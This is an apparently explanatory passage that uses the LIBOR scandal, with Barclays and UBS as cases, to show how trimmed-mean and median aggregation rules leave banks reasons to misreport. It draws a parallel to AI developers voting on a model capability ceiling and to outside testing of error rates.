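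Trimming did not remove the incentive to misreport, as students also found in the laboratory. Suppose the 16 honest reports run from 5.01% to 5.16% in steps of 0.01 percentage points. The middle eight average 5.085%. If the bank at 5.05% reports 5.20% instead, the administrator discards the 5.20%, but 5.13% replaces 5.05% in the middle eight and the average rises to 5.095%. On a three-month contract for $10 billion, that increase is worth $250,000.

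A median would not have solved this. In the same example, the eighth-lowest report would have risen from 5.08% to 5.09%. The median rule removes the reason to lie about which result a participant wants, but banks reported a fact for LIBOR, their borrowing cost. A trader who profits from a higher rate wants it as high as possible, and a median gives that trader no reason to report the bank's borrowing cost truthfully.

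The wording of a vote on an AI bound therefore matters. Under a median rule, developers have no reason to exaggerate when the organiser asks which ceiling they want. But if the organiser asks for the highest safe ceiling, a developer that wants 80 has a reason to report 80 even if its own tests suggest that the limit is 50.

Barclays also misreported to protect its reputation. During the financial crisis, a high figure suggested that other banks were nervous about lending to it, and the administrator published each bank's report. Senior managers worried about bad press, so Barclays lowered its figures. Its motive resembles that of the developer who reports a low ceiling to look responsible. A 2013 reform weakened this motive by delaying the publication of individual reports by three months.

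Other banks enlisted outsiders. In December 2012 the same regulator fined UBS £160 million after finding that it had made corrupt payments to brokers, who helped it influence what other banks on the panel reported. In the example above, three low-reporting banks acting together could have raised the rate by 0.03 percentage points, three times as much as one bank could alone.

Regulators replaced LIBOR in most contracts with rates calculated from actual transactions. Similarly, outside tests could replace a developer's own claims about its model's error rate.
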